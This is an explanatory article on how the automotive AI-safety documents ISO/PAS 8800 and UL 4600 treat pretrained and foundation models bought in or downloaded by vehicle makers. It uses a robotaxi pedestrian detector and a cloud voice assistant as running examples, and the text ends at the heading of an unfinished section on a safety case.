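# Pretrained and foundation models as components under ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

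## Pretrained models in vehicles and the standards that apply to them

A pretrained model is a machine-learning model that has been trained, usually by another company, before anyone adapts it to a product or installs it in one. A foundation model is a large pretrained model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Road vehicles now use both, for tasks ranging from detecting pedestrians to interpreting a driver's requests. The supplier is the party that trains the model and provides it, whether by selling it, publishing it or renting out access. The integrator, usually the vehicle maker, builds the model into a vehicle and is responsible for the safety of the whole vehicle.

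ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. UL 4600 (third edition, March 2023), from the American body UL Standards & Engagement, covers the safety of vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Neither is specific to pretrained models. An integrator who wants to use such a model has to work out how general requirements for AI components or bought-in parts apply to a model that its supplier didn't make for a particular product.

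### How a pretrained model gets into a car

Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, called weights or parameters, until its outputs fit the training data. For a foundation model, that data may be text or images gathered from across the web, and the developers need not have vehicles in mind. The model is then usually fine-tuned, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples from its intended task, such as street footage with the pedestrians marked. Fine-tuning starts from the weights produced by the broad training, and its effects can be hard to predict. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, a safety appraisal from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on seemingly harmless data had unintended consequences.

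The resulting model is often too big for a vehicle. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), the data sheet for a driving model with 34 billion parameters, lists a peak memory use of about 76 GB on a data-centre processor. NVIDIA's in-vehicle computer, DRIVE AGX Thor, has 64 GB, so the model would not fit in that configuration.

Distillation is a common way around this. Engineers run the large model (the teacher) on many inputs and train a smaller model (the student) to reproduce its outputs or internal representations. The student, which goes into the car, is a new model with its own weights, so the teacher's test results do not automatically hold for it. A developer can also start from a smaller pretrained model. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model with 2 billion parameters built that way. On Thor, it takes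 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn camera images into a planned path, and a car at 50 km/h travels between two and three metres in that time.

### Three forms of supply

How much an integrator can find out about a model depends heavily on how the model reaches it.

When a vehicle uses a closed model online, the weights stay on the supplier's servers, and the vehicle sends requests and receives answers. The integrator can study the inputs and outputs and read whatever documentation the supplier publishes, but it cannot inspect the model itself.

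The supplier of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, and anyone who accepts the licence can download, run and fine-tune them. NVIDIA's Alpamayo family is the obvious driving example in 2026. The models take camera video and produce a planned path and a written explanation of the manoeuvre. Their licence has allowed commercial use since August. NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models around late 2026 or early 2027, and it warns against counting the more than 600,000 downloads as deployments.

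A driving model's weights can be public when its training data and methods are not. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), from KE:SAI, a research group that publishes driving models, notes that NVIDIA released the weights of Alpamayo 1 and the code to run them, but not the 80,000 hours of curated driving data or the training recipe. NVIDIA also keeps private the roughly 115,000 hours of video it used to train the newer Alpamayo 2 Super, though it separately offers a public dataset of 1,700 hours. KE:SAI calls a model "fully open" if its data, code and evaluations are released too. The group's own release meets that definition, with a log of more than 50 experiments that includes the failures. At 68 million parameters, its model is about 500 times smaller than Alpamayo 2 Super, yet it scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in NVIDIA's driving simulator. A driving model with a complete public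 record is therefore possible, at least at that scale, but most of the models an integrator might want do not come with one.

The remaining option is to build the model in-house, as Waymo does for its robotaxis. The Waymo Foundation Model supports the company's driving software, its simulator and the system that grades its driving. Waymo distils large teacher models into the smaller ones that run on board. However, one part of the model, which interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead, builds on a general-purpose model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes that part as trained using Gemini, from its sister company Google, and then fine-tuned on Waymo's own driving data. Common ownership probably makes records easier to get, but Gemini was still not designed for driving.

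### What language models do in cars

Most of the models above process camera images. Language models have other uses, which Feakins and colleagues sort into four groups. Support covers tasks that do not directly affect safety, such as voice recognition for the entertainment system. In risk assessment, engineers use a language model before a vehicle goes on sale to help list what could go wrong across a range of driving conditions. In real-time decision assistance, the model monitors or explains what an automated driving system is doing, for instance by telling the passenger why the car is turning. In real-time control or planning, the model's output moves the vehicle, for instance when it converts a spoken request to turn right into instructions that the car carries out.

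The groups differ in what can prevent a wrong output from causing an accident. A misheard song title harms nobody. A hazard that the model leaves off an engineer's list can reach the road only if the engineers miss it too. In control, the integrator's checks may be the only safeguard, which is why most of the difficulty lies there. A system can also move easily from one group to another. A voice assistant that begins as support becomes a control system when an update lets it change lanes, even if its language model is unchanged.

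### The family of standards

Car safety engineers divide hazards partly by cause. ISO 26262, the oldest of the standards discussed here, covers functional safety, which means protection against hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. For example, a sensor cable breaks, a memory chip corrupts a value, or a programmer leaves in a bug. The standard does not cover how well a system performs when everything works. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (ISO, 2018) explicitly excludes "nominal performance", and the first edition (ISO, 2011) had already applied this exclusion even to functions with their own performance standards, such as adaptive cruise control.

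That leaves a large gap for any system that has to interpret its surroundings. A car's camera can work perfectly and its software can be free of bugs, yet the car can still fail to recognise a person against a low sun. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such hazards and traces them to two kinds of insufficiency. The specification may be inadequate, for example because its writers never considered people walking on a motorway. Or the specification may be sound but the system not good enough to meet it, as with the camera facing the sun. The standard applies to driving automation from level 1, where the system helps with steering or speed, to level 5, where it drives everywhere by itself. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and communication with a back office that can affect the vehicle's decisions. ISO 26262 covers faults, and cybersecurity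 threats are outside the scope of ISO 21448.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers hardware errors and systematic errors in AI elements. It also covers "output insufficiencies", which are unsafe or inadequate outputs from an AI system that has no broken part or coding error. Both a trained model and the larger system around it count as AI elements. The document focuses on machine learning but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

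UL 4600, by contrast, starts with the finished product. It centers on the safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. The argument has to cover the whole "item", a deliberately broad term. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) includes in it any infrastructure, service or support process that materially affects safety, even if it would not normally be considered part of the vehicle. A company could therefore use all four documents on one robotaxi, and each would apply to the same pedestrian detector.

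These documents differ in formal status. ISO's *Consumers and Standards* defines a standard as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are full International Standards. ISO/PAS 8800 is a Publicly Available Specification, a type of document that ISO uses to meet urgent market needs. ISO must convert a PAS into an International Standard or withdraw it within six years, which for ISO/PAS 8800 means by December 2030. ISO has already marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision, along with ISO 21448 and the main relevant parts of ISO 26262, so the boundaries between them may change.

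Conformity with these standards is voluntary by default. Regulators can make a standard mandatory by writing it into law, but, as ISO notes, only where that law applies. A contract can also make a standard binding between two companies, and IACET (2026), an accreditor of training providers, observes that this is how voluntary standards become requirements for many organisations. A vehicle maker that orders a brake controller can require conformity in the purchase contract, but one that downloads open weights under a standard licence has not negotiated any terms that would require it.

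ISO's *Conformity assessment* describes a certificate as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process or service meets specific requirements. ISO does not issue certificates itself. A certificate may cover less than a buyer expects. For example, NVIDIA's in-vehicle operating system, DriveOS, is certified under ISO 26262 at ASIL D, the standard's strictest level, but the certification does not cover a driving model that runs on it. NVIDIA also markets Alpamayo's written explanations as support for safety work aligned with ISO/PAS 8800. This is a supplier's view of how useful its product is, without the independent assurance that a certificate provides.

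### Two running examples

Two invented but realistic cases will help to show where the requirements hold and where they give way.

In example A, a robotaxi company builds a pedestrian detector from an open-weight vision encoder that another company trained on images from the web. The encoder is a network that turns an image into a compact numerical description. The robotaxi company adds a layer that marks people in the image, fine-tunes the combined network on its own street footage and runs it on board the vehicle. No human supervises the driving. Example A clearly falls within the scope of both documents, because the detector is an AI element in a production vehicle, which ISO/PAS 8800 covers, and UL 4600 was written for products like the robotaxi.

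In example B, a person drives an ordinary car with a voice assistant. The driver says "move over to the right", software turns the speech into text, and the car sends the text to a closed language model on its supplier's servers. The model's reply selects a manoeuvre, which the car performs. The open-source project Talk2Drive, which Feakins and colleagues tested, is similar. A language model interprets the driver's transcribed speech, and the software converts the answer into a command that controls the vehicle.

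The documents fit example B much less well. ISO/PAS 8800 covers interactions between a vehicle and AI elements outside it, such as the language model in example B, but it excludes the development of those elements. It can serve only as a reference for that development where the elements have no safety guidance of their own. Under UL 4600, the online service would count as part of the item, but the standard is written for driving that nobody supervises, and the driver's vigilance and responsibilities are out of scope. Parts of it may still help. ISO 21448 arguably fits best because it covers driver assistance and back-office communication, though it has no special provisions for language models. The integrator in example B therefore has the least access to its model and the least complete guidance on how to deal with that.

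### Evidence about how a component came to be

In both examples, the obstacle for the integrator is that ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 call for evidence about how a component was developed, including the data behind it, as well as how it performs. With conventional software, engineers can write down what a program should do and check the code against it. National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that a machine-learning component has no such independent description, because its data specifies its correct functioning. That specification is always incomplete, since nobody can collect every possible combination of inputs, so safety depends on the model behaving sensibly in the gaps between its training examples. Evidence about the data matters because an integrator who does not know what the examples were cannot tell where those gaps are.

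The industry has documented the whole life of models that carmakers commission or train themselves, from data collection to final testing. Feakins and colleagues argue that this practice doesn't work for general-purpose models, because the integrator controls neither the data nor the training decisions. They separate upstream assurance, which covers the general-purpose model, from downstream assurance, which covers its use in a specific vehicle. The integrator has to provide the downstream assurance but depends on the upstream assurance to do so.

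Even a cooperative supplier may publish few details about its training data. In its data sheet for Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA gives the total hours of video, the types of sensor and the number of written explanations in the training set, and tells integrators that they must test further with data from their own use. This is reasonable, but it leaves the integrator to produce most of the evidence. NVIDIA at least had driving in mind, whereas the supplier of the web-trained encoder in example A had no reason to count the wheelchair users or night scenes in its images and may have no record of them. A confidentiality agreement could give an integrator access to a supplier's secret records, but it would not help if the supplier never kept any.

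## What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of an AI component

ISO/PAS 8800 is 172 pages long. Clauses 1 to 6 cover scope, vocabulary and concepts, and Clauses 7 to 15 contain the requirements. *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, counts 49 requirements. The word "shall" marks a requirement, which a company must meet to claim conformity. Each clause from 7 to 15 ends with a list of work products, which are the documents and other results a company must produce as evidence.

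The requirements are general because, as ISO explains in the introduction, AI has too many uses in vehicles and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on the process or the product. The document concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument for each project. This argument has the same role for the AI system as a safety case has for a whole product. An integrator can therefore choose its own kind of evidence, but cannot be sure that an assessor will accept it. O'Brien (2025), in *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, a presentation from the certification company exida, welcomes the room for new techniques. She adds that the industry has not yet agreed how to meet the requirements, for example how to show that the risk from AI is acceptably low.

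### From a vehicle hazard to a requirement on the model

ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis, so the AI safety lifecycle starts with the vehicle maker using ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to work out what could go wrong with the vehicle. The vehicle maker then assigns safety requirements to the AI system. Under Clause 9 of ISO/PAS 8800, engineers refine those requirements until they can test a model against them.

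Hawkins (2025) works through this for a stop-sign detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a report for the British standards body BSI. The vehicle-level analysis sets a limit on missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. The camera captures each sign many times as the car approaches, so the engineers convert that limit into a requirement on single frames. The model must detect the sign, in the correct place, in 95% of the frames that show one within 80 metres. Other requirements limit false detections and allow a position error of at most 1.2 metres. The engineers then combine all three into mean average precision, a score that reflects missed, false and badly placed detections. The model must score at least 0.90, even in rain, fog or glare, or when signs are damaged or partly hidden.

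Converting a requirement per sign into one per frame is difficult because misses in successive frames may not be independent. If they were, a model that just met the 95% figure would miss three in a row about once in 8,000 times (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). But a branch that hides the sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next two, so the true rate could be much higher. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that earlier work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that no such conversion is available for level 3 systems, which drive themselves in some conditions but can ask the driver to take over.

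A pretrained model makes the conversion no easier. The encoder in example A might come with a published score for sorting web images into categories, which an engineer cannot compare with a permissible number of missed pedestrians. However, engineers can apply Clause 9 without knowing how the supplier trained the model, because the clause's requirements mostly concern behaviour. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chipmaker Qualcomm, lists sources for these requirements, including the definition of the inputs, desired properties such as robustness, the safety analysis and weaknesses that appear in operation. One of its illustrative requirements, which an integrator could also write for a downloaded model, is for a module that checks whether the car is on a road where hands-off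 driving is allowed. The module's accuracy must fall by less than 1% when the satellite position is wrong by up to five metres.

The lifecycle also allows for a model that falls short. According to Hawkins, the AI team must tell the people responsible for the surrounding system if the AI system does not fully meet its requirements or meets them for only part of its input space. If the detector in example A works poorly at night, the robotaxi company could decide not to operate at night. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), a case study from the Swedish research institute RISE, mentions other possible responses, such as adding a different type of sensor or a redundant system.

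### Design, data, testing and operation

Clause 10, on design, requires the integrator to justify its choice of AI technology and define measures that reduce the risk from the model's errors. Clause 11 requires it to define a lifecycle for its datasets and link each dataset requirement to the safety requirements. Clause 12 requires tests of the integrated system and of any AI component that can run alone. Clause 13 covers safety analysis, in which engineers look for the causes of errors and may then go back to change the data, the design or the requirements. Clause 14 covers monitoring on the road and, as Abbaspour and colleagues note, requires re-approval of any modified AI system before it returns to operation.

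The assurance argument, under Clause 8, is developed alongside the other work. Hawkins builds the argument for the stop-sign detector in five parts as the work proceeds, from the requirements through the data and the choice of model to the verification results. With a pretrained model, the integrator can still write the requirements and run the tests itself, but the part about data is incomplete if the integrator knows only the data it used for fine-tuning.

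### What stays under ISO 26262

ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so a company developing an AI function needs to know which document applies to which part. Skoglund and colleagues distinguish three levels, which are the AI system, the AI component and the AI model. An AI system is the whole AI-based element. Its AI components may be AI models or the steps that prepare a model's input and process its output. An AI model, such as a trained neural network with its weights, draws inferences from the input. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the AI system as a whole and to the models in it. ISO 26262 applies to the complete vehicle function, everything outside the AI system, and AI components that are not models.

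In example A, the code that resizes each camera image would therefore come under ISO 26262, while the encoder and the layer added to it would come under ISO/PAS 8800. ISO 26262 also covers hardware faults. If a memory chip flips a bit in one of the encoder's weights, that is a random hardware fault, even if it leads to a missed pedestrian.

This division gives engineers a reason to move safety requirements away from the model. Skoglund and colleagues study a neural network that estimates the remaining charge in an electric car's battery. A wrong estimate can lead to overcharging and, in extreme cases, a battery fire. Their design adds a simple non-AI monitor that checks voltage and temperature and can block the network's output. Engineers can develop the monitor under ISO 26262 with established methods. However, the network has no safety requirements only if the monitor can catch every dangerous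 way the network might fail. This monitor cannot, so some safety requirements, and therefore ISO/PAS 8800, still apply to the network.

### What the scope statement covers

The scope statement limits ISO/PAS 8800 to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It excludes electronic systems unique to special vehicles, such as those designed for drivers with disabilities. Within those limits, it is wider than ISO 21448. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, whose development is covered by ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 also applies only if engineers could foreseeably assign a safety requirement to the AI, either because the AI performs the function or because it acts as a safeguard.

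Nothing in the scope statement depends on who trained a model, so the detector in example A is in scope, web-trained encoder included.

In example B, the integrator first has to decide whether the language model has any safety requirements. ISO 26262 rates a hazard by the severity of the harm, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. The lowest-rated hazards get the label QM (quality management), which means they need no safety integrity level. Because a driver supervises the car, the integrator might label a wrongly chosen lane change QM and conclude that the model has no safety requirements.

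Abbaspour and colleagues argue that this would be a mistake. In their example, a hands-off driving system wrongly switches on while the car is on a road beside a motorway. The ISO 26262 analysis rates this QM because the driver is responsible for using the system only where it is meant to work. Under the ISO 21448 analysis, the same error could cause severe injuries, so the remaining risk has to be assessed. They consider ISO/PAS 8800 essential for the AI components involved in this kind of hazard. The same reasoning would apply to a voice assistant that changes lanes.

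The bigger problem in example B is that the model runs on a server, so only the vehicle's interactions with it are in scope. ISO gives an outside element that detects objects as an example of something that directly affects safety, and a language model that selects the manoeuvre affects safety at least as directly. The integrator therefore has to deal with wrong, late and missing replies. On the development of outside elements, ISO says only that they "can" conform to safety guidance from their own field, and that ISO/PAS 8800 "can" serve as a reference where no such guidance exists. In ISO documents "can" expresses a possibility, so neither sentence requires anything of the supplier.

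The other parts of example B are easier to classify. If the speech recogniser is a neural network in the car, it is an AI element within the vehicle. The code that turns the model's reply into a command is ordinary software under ISO 26262.

If the integrator replaces the online model with an open-weight one installed in the car, the new model is an AI element within the vehicle and its development is in scope, although a wrong reply would cause the same lane change as before. The exclusion therefore leaves the integrator with less to prove about the online model, even though it knows less about that model than about the open-weight one. Still, a committee on road vehicles has good reason not to write rules for every server a car might contact.

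ISO/PAS 8800 is also limited in its technical detail. It covers the principles of "established and well-understood" classes of machine learning, and the detailed guidance in Clause 9 is for supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the correct answer. That guidance suits the fine-tuning in example A, where people have marked the pedestrians in the street footage, but is less suited to pretraining, because foundation models learn mostly from data that nobody has labelled for the purpose. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the data clause also applies to semi-supervised and unsupervised learning.

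### Where a pretrained model can enter

The scope statement, the introduction and the headings in the published contents list do not mention pretrained, third-party or foundation models. The published list gives the annexes' titles but not their sections. ISO has also made public the contents of an August 2024 draft, which does list those sections, and their headings do not mention such models either. Hawkins's summary of the requirements includes no separate provision for them. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore probably contains no dedicated rules for these models, though the body text may mention them in passing. For language models in particular, Feakins and colleagues find only a few short sections on value alignment. An integrator has to fit a pretrained model under more general headings, several of which could apply.

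**Transfer learning** means using what a model learned on one task as the starting point for another, usually by fine-tuning. The draft covers it in about a page of Annex G, which is informative and so offers guidance without adding requirements. The page appears among "training safety measures", which suggests that the drafters saw transfer learning mainly as a way to improve a model and less as a source of risk. Hawkins uses it for the stop-sign detector, which starts from the weights of a network previously used in an autonomous truck. The justification is that the truck and the new vehicle encounter sufficiently similar scenes, and the developers record their choices in a log. The example includes no records of the truck network's training data. That may be acceptable between two driving systems, but it would be much harder to argue that photographs from the web resemble the view from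 a robotaxi.

The draft places knowledge distillation, the teacher-student method, in a part of Annex G about the target execution environment, the computer on which the model will finally run. A section on analysing differences follows immediately. This placement suggests that the main concern is whether the student still behaves as intended on the vehicle's hardware. Comparing the two models would help check this, but it would not reveal a flaw that the student had copied from its teacher.

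**Synthetic data.** A pretrained model can also influence a detector through the detector's training data, without supplying any weights. The developers in Hawkins's example have too few images with heavy rain, so they use generative AI to add rain and glare to existing images, and they check a random sample of the results. If the generated rain is unrealistic, the detector learns to recognise signs in conditions that differ from real rain.

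**Development tools.** Clause 15 concerns confidence in AI development frameworks, the software libraries used to build and train networks, and in other tools. Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026), an article from an engineering software vendor, describes the clause as covering both AI-based and traditional tools, and predicts that a future standard, ISO 22440, will consolidate it. A distillation teacher or an image generator might count as an AI-based tool. Yet the scope statement excludes specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods. The article's description is compatible with this exclusion if Clause 15 requires confidence in such a tool without explaining how to obtain it, but that would not help the integrator much.

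Annex C of ISO/PAS 8800 examines where ISO 26262 does not fit machine learning and adapts its parts on system and software development. Annex F discusses how to identify software units, the smallest pieces that engineers test separately, within a neural network. An integrator could try to treat a bought-in encoder as one of these units, or as existing software to be reused, which is the subject of a separate document, ISO/PAS 8926.

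### What a pretrained encoder counts as

These entry points lead to different classifications of the encoder in example A, and the amount of evidence needed depends heavily on which classification an integrator adopts. The table gives one interpretation of what each would involve.

| If the encoder counts as | Main provisions | Evidence the integrator would need |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model | ISO/PAS 8800, Clauses 9 to 14 | Requirements, data records, tests and safety analysis, with the web images included in the data |
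| A software component | ISO 26262 as adapted in Annex C, or ISO/PAS 8926 | A specification of what the encoder should do, and tests against it |
| The output of a tool | ISO/PAS 8800, Clause 15 | Grounds for trusting the supplier's training software, or checks that would catch its errors |
| A starting value for training | ISO/PAS 8800, Clause 10, with the guidance on transfer learning | A reason for choosing these weights, then data records and tests for the fine-tuned network |

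The software classification works for the code that loads and runs the encoder, but not for the weights. O'Brien lists standard checks that do not apply directly to typical AI models, including tracing each requirement to the code that implements it, measuring how much of the code the tests exercise, and testing units separately. Treating the encoder as a tool's output deals with mistakes that the training software introduces, but that software could work perfectly and still train the encoder on images with almost no wheelchair users.

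The remaining options are the AI model and the starting value. Hawkins's truck example follows the starting-value approach. There is a fair case for doing the same in example A, because fine-tuning changes the weights and the finished detector's performance is what matters on the road. The case is weaker if the company freezes the encoder and trains only the added layer, as developers often do to save computing, because the encoder weights in the vehicle are then exactly those the supplier produced. Even with full fine-tuning, the street footage may contain so few examples of a rare sight that the detector's response to it still depends largely on the pretraining.

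The encoder and the added layer together clearly fit Skoglund and colleagues' description of an AI model. In Hawkins's restatement of the requirements, developers must train an AI model on "the training dataset" and define a lifecycle for the datasets "used in the development of the AI system". This wording allows two readings of which data counts. Taken literally, it includes the web images, so the robotaxi company would have to arrange a safety analysis of pictures it has never seen. On a narrower reading, the AI system's development begins when the company downloads the encoder, and only the street footage counts. ISO/PAS 8800 takes its AI vocabulary largely from ISO/IEC 22989, but a draft amendment to that standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), defines an AI model as a model "used in an AI system",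 whatever its origin.

An integrator is probably safer treating the finished network as an AI model and stating in the assurance argument what it does not know about the pretraining. It can then try to compensate with tests and operating limits. The assessor would decide whether that is enough, and there are few precedents. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed 12 practitioners, most of them in Sweden, about how their industry applies ISO/PAS 8800. Some knew the document, but the interviews revealed hardly any formal company processes for conforming to it.

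### The planned ISO 8800 series

The successor to ISO/PAS 8800 could settle the question. ISO marked the document for revision on 10 February 2026. It had considered another PAS, in two parts, but dropped that plan and abandoned *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* on 16 March. On 7 October it registered two projects for full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the terms and concepts for the whole series. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will contain the lifecycle and general requirements, independent of any AI technology or application. Later parts are meant to refine those requirements for specific methods, such as machine learning, and to leave room for new methods.

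Both projects are at an early stage, and their scope texts may change. As registered, the texts cover the risk from "AI errors" in systems installed in series-production vehicles. Unlike the 2024 scope and the abandoned proposal, they do not mention AI elements outside the vehicle, either to include their interactions or to exclude their development. This omission matters for example B. Unless ISO restores the sentences about outside elements or deals with the matter in the requirements, the position of an online language model will be less clear than it is now.

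ISO is also preparing a technical report, ISO/TR 25016, on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases. Work began on 2 June 2026. Technical reports do not set requirements, but a worked example with an open-weight encoder would show integrators and assessors what evidence the responsible working group considers adequate.

Rules on pretrained models fit better in the general parts of the series than in the later parts on methods. An encoder that a robotaxi company trains itself and one that it downloads can have the same architecture and learning method but differ in who trained them and what the integrator can find out about the training. A part organised by method could easily miss that difference. Part 1 could define a pretrained model and state whether its original training data belongs to the development of the AI system. Part 2 could specify what an integrator must do when the records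 of that data are missing. A later part on machine learning could add technical detail, such as how to test whether fine-tuning has removed a weakness that was already in the encoder.

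## What UL 4600 asks of a bought-in component

Under ISO/PAS 8800, the evidence an integrator needs depends on how it classifies the encoder in example A. That classification is less important under UL 4600, because the safety case has to cover everything that materially affects the safety of the item, whoever made it. The robotaxi company therefore has to cover the encoder however it classifies it, but has more freedom in how it argues that the encoder is safe enough.

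### Requirements on the argument

Underwriters Laboratories, which first published UL 4600, explains in *Intent and key principles* that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria or acceptable level of risk and does not mandate any technology. A robotaxi, for example, can use lidar or rely on cameras alone. The standard does not prescribe an overall design process either. According to the American National Standards Institute's catalogue entry for the first edition, it requires a few work products, such as a hazard log, but a company can use any reasonable method to list its hazards. Some engineers therefore combine it with a document that covers process in more detail. Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026), in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, use ISO 5083 for design, verification and validation.

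Each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement, followed by a list of "prompt elements", which are matters the safety case must consider. They are unrelated to language model prompts. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* gives lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road as examples. Each prompt element has one of four grades: mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. A company can skip those that do not matter for its vehicle.

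However, the lists are not exhaustive. Under the third edition's scope clause, reproduced in GlobalSpec's *UL Standard for Safety Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), design teams are expected to add anything else relevant to their product. The robotaxi company could not justify ignoring the web images used to train its encoder because no prompt element mentions them.

The company also sets its own safety target. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) sets out the definitions. An item is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable "as defined by the safety case", and risk is acceptable if it is low enough to achieve the overall risk determined in the safety case. That overall risk covers the whole item, whereas carmakers using ISO 26262 usually judge hazards one at a time. One highly recommended prompt element is to add up all the item's risks. The robotaxi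 company would therefore need to estimate how much risk its pedestrian detector contributes, and unknown weaknesses in the encoder make that estimate uncertain.

UL 4600 first appeared in April 2020. The second edition followed in March 2022, and the current third edition added autonomous trucks. The public voting draft, Underwriters Laboratories' *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019* (2019), describes the vast majority of its content as identical to the first edition. It is a less reliable guide to the current text because, according to UL, the second edition changed the requirements on safety cases, hazards, sensors, object tracking and assessment. More changes may be coming. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's notice *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a committee meeting on 23 April 2026 to discuss proposals and comments from a recent preliminary review.

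### One prompt element, step by step

The third edition's scope clause uses snow to show how a company deals with a prompt element. A company that decides its vehicles will drive in snow has to argue in the safety case that the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it excludes snow from the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the system is meant to operate.

A company that excludes snow must also argue that the exclusion does not itself cause unacceptable risk, since unforecast snow could start falling during a trip. In the clause's example, the company argues that the vehicle can end the trip by stopping in its lane despite the snow. It also argues, with evidence, that snow is so rare in that location that the added risk from occasional stops is acceptable.

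That second argument depends on the harm from each stop as well as the frequency of snow. Koopman and Widen report that the San Francisco fire department recorded 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. Nobody definitively showed that any of them injured a person, but a stopped vehicle can delay a fire engine. Unexpected snow would also affect every robotaxi in the city at once, so the company could not treat the stops as isolated events.

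The vehicle also has to recognise when it has left its ODD. Koopman and Widen consider this a fundamental difficulty for machine learning, because a model may not detect something that matters for safety but that its training did not capture. They give the example of a network trained on too few people in yellow clothing, which might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person.

If the robotaxi company in example A excludes night driving, a timetable would keep most trips in daylight, but the safety case would still have to cover trips that run late and unlit tunnels. The company could not exclude wheelchair users this way, because no map, timetable or weather forecast can keep them off the route. If it suspects that the web images contained too few wheelchair users, it needs evidence about how well the vehicle detects them.

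### Machine learning and flawed data

The scope clause covers the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased data, explicitly including machine-learning training data. It does not distinguish between data the company collected and data a supplier used. The company has to argue that the risk is acceptable despite such flaws.

This wording suits a pretrained model better than the literal reading of ISO/PAS 8800, which would require a safety analysis of the web images. Under UL 4600, the company could accept that it will never see the images and argue instead about their possible effects on the detector, though that argument may fail.

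The more detailed provisions on sensing, perception and machine learning are in sections 8.3 to 8.5. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which is based on the voting draft, finds that they specify claims for the manufacturer to support but leave it some freedom in how. Section 8.4.1, for example, covers the claim that perception performs acceptably. The evidence must include at least the false negative rate, which measures missed objects, and the false positive rate, which measures detections of objects that aren't there. Other relevant metrics can supplement them.

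The robotaxi company can measure both rates on its own street footage without the supplier's help. But an overall rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the test footage shows 1,000 pedestrians, five of them in wheelchairs, and the detector misses only those five. Its false negative rate is 0.5% overall but 100% for wheelchair users. The company would see this only if it thought to calculate the rate for wheelchair users separately. Records of the pretraining data would help it decide which groups to check.

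### Off-the-shelf and legacy components

UL 4600 covers bought-in parts in a chapter on tool qualification, commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) components and legacy components. A COTS component is bought as it is rather than developed for the product, and a legacy component is carried over from earlier use. Koopman, who wrote the original proposal for the standard, covers all three topics in one chapter of his introduction to it, *The UL 4600 Guidebook* (2022). UL Solutions' 2024 course outline, *Autonomy safety training for engineers developing self-driving technology*, still groups them together, so the topic appears to have survived into the third edition.

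A frozen encoder fits the description of a COTS component fairly well, although the company may have downloaded it for free. A fine-tuned encoder fits less well because the company has changed it. A distillation teacher is again closer to a tool.

Neither the scope clause nor Koopman's summaries of the standard mention a special rule for components with unknown training data or missing design evidence. The chapter itself may cover missing design evidence, since buyers of off-the-shelf parts often lack it. Medical device makers must already follow special procedures for software of unknown provenance (SOUP). *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (2021) argues for applying those procedures to machine-learning models. It also proposes guidelines on how to assess the way a supplier developed a model and what data the supplier should give the manufacturer. An integrator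 of driving systems could use similar guidelines when asking a supplier for evidence.

The scope clause allows a safety case to take credit for conformity with other standards, and to use different standards for different subsystems. An ISO 26262 certificate for the vehicle's operating system could therefore support the argument about the operating system, but not about the encoder.

The supplier might also cite the encoder's service history, pointing out that thousands of companies have used it for years without serious complaints. The scope clause includes field reports among the data that may be incomplete or biased, so the robotaxi company would have to examine where those reports came from. If most users sort holiday photographs, nobody may have noticed that the encoder represents pedestrians poorly at dusk, and hardly anyone would have reported it. A record from other robotaxis would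 be much more relevant if they used the same version of the encoder on similar streets.

### Part of a safety case for example A

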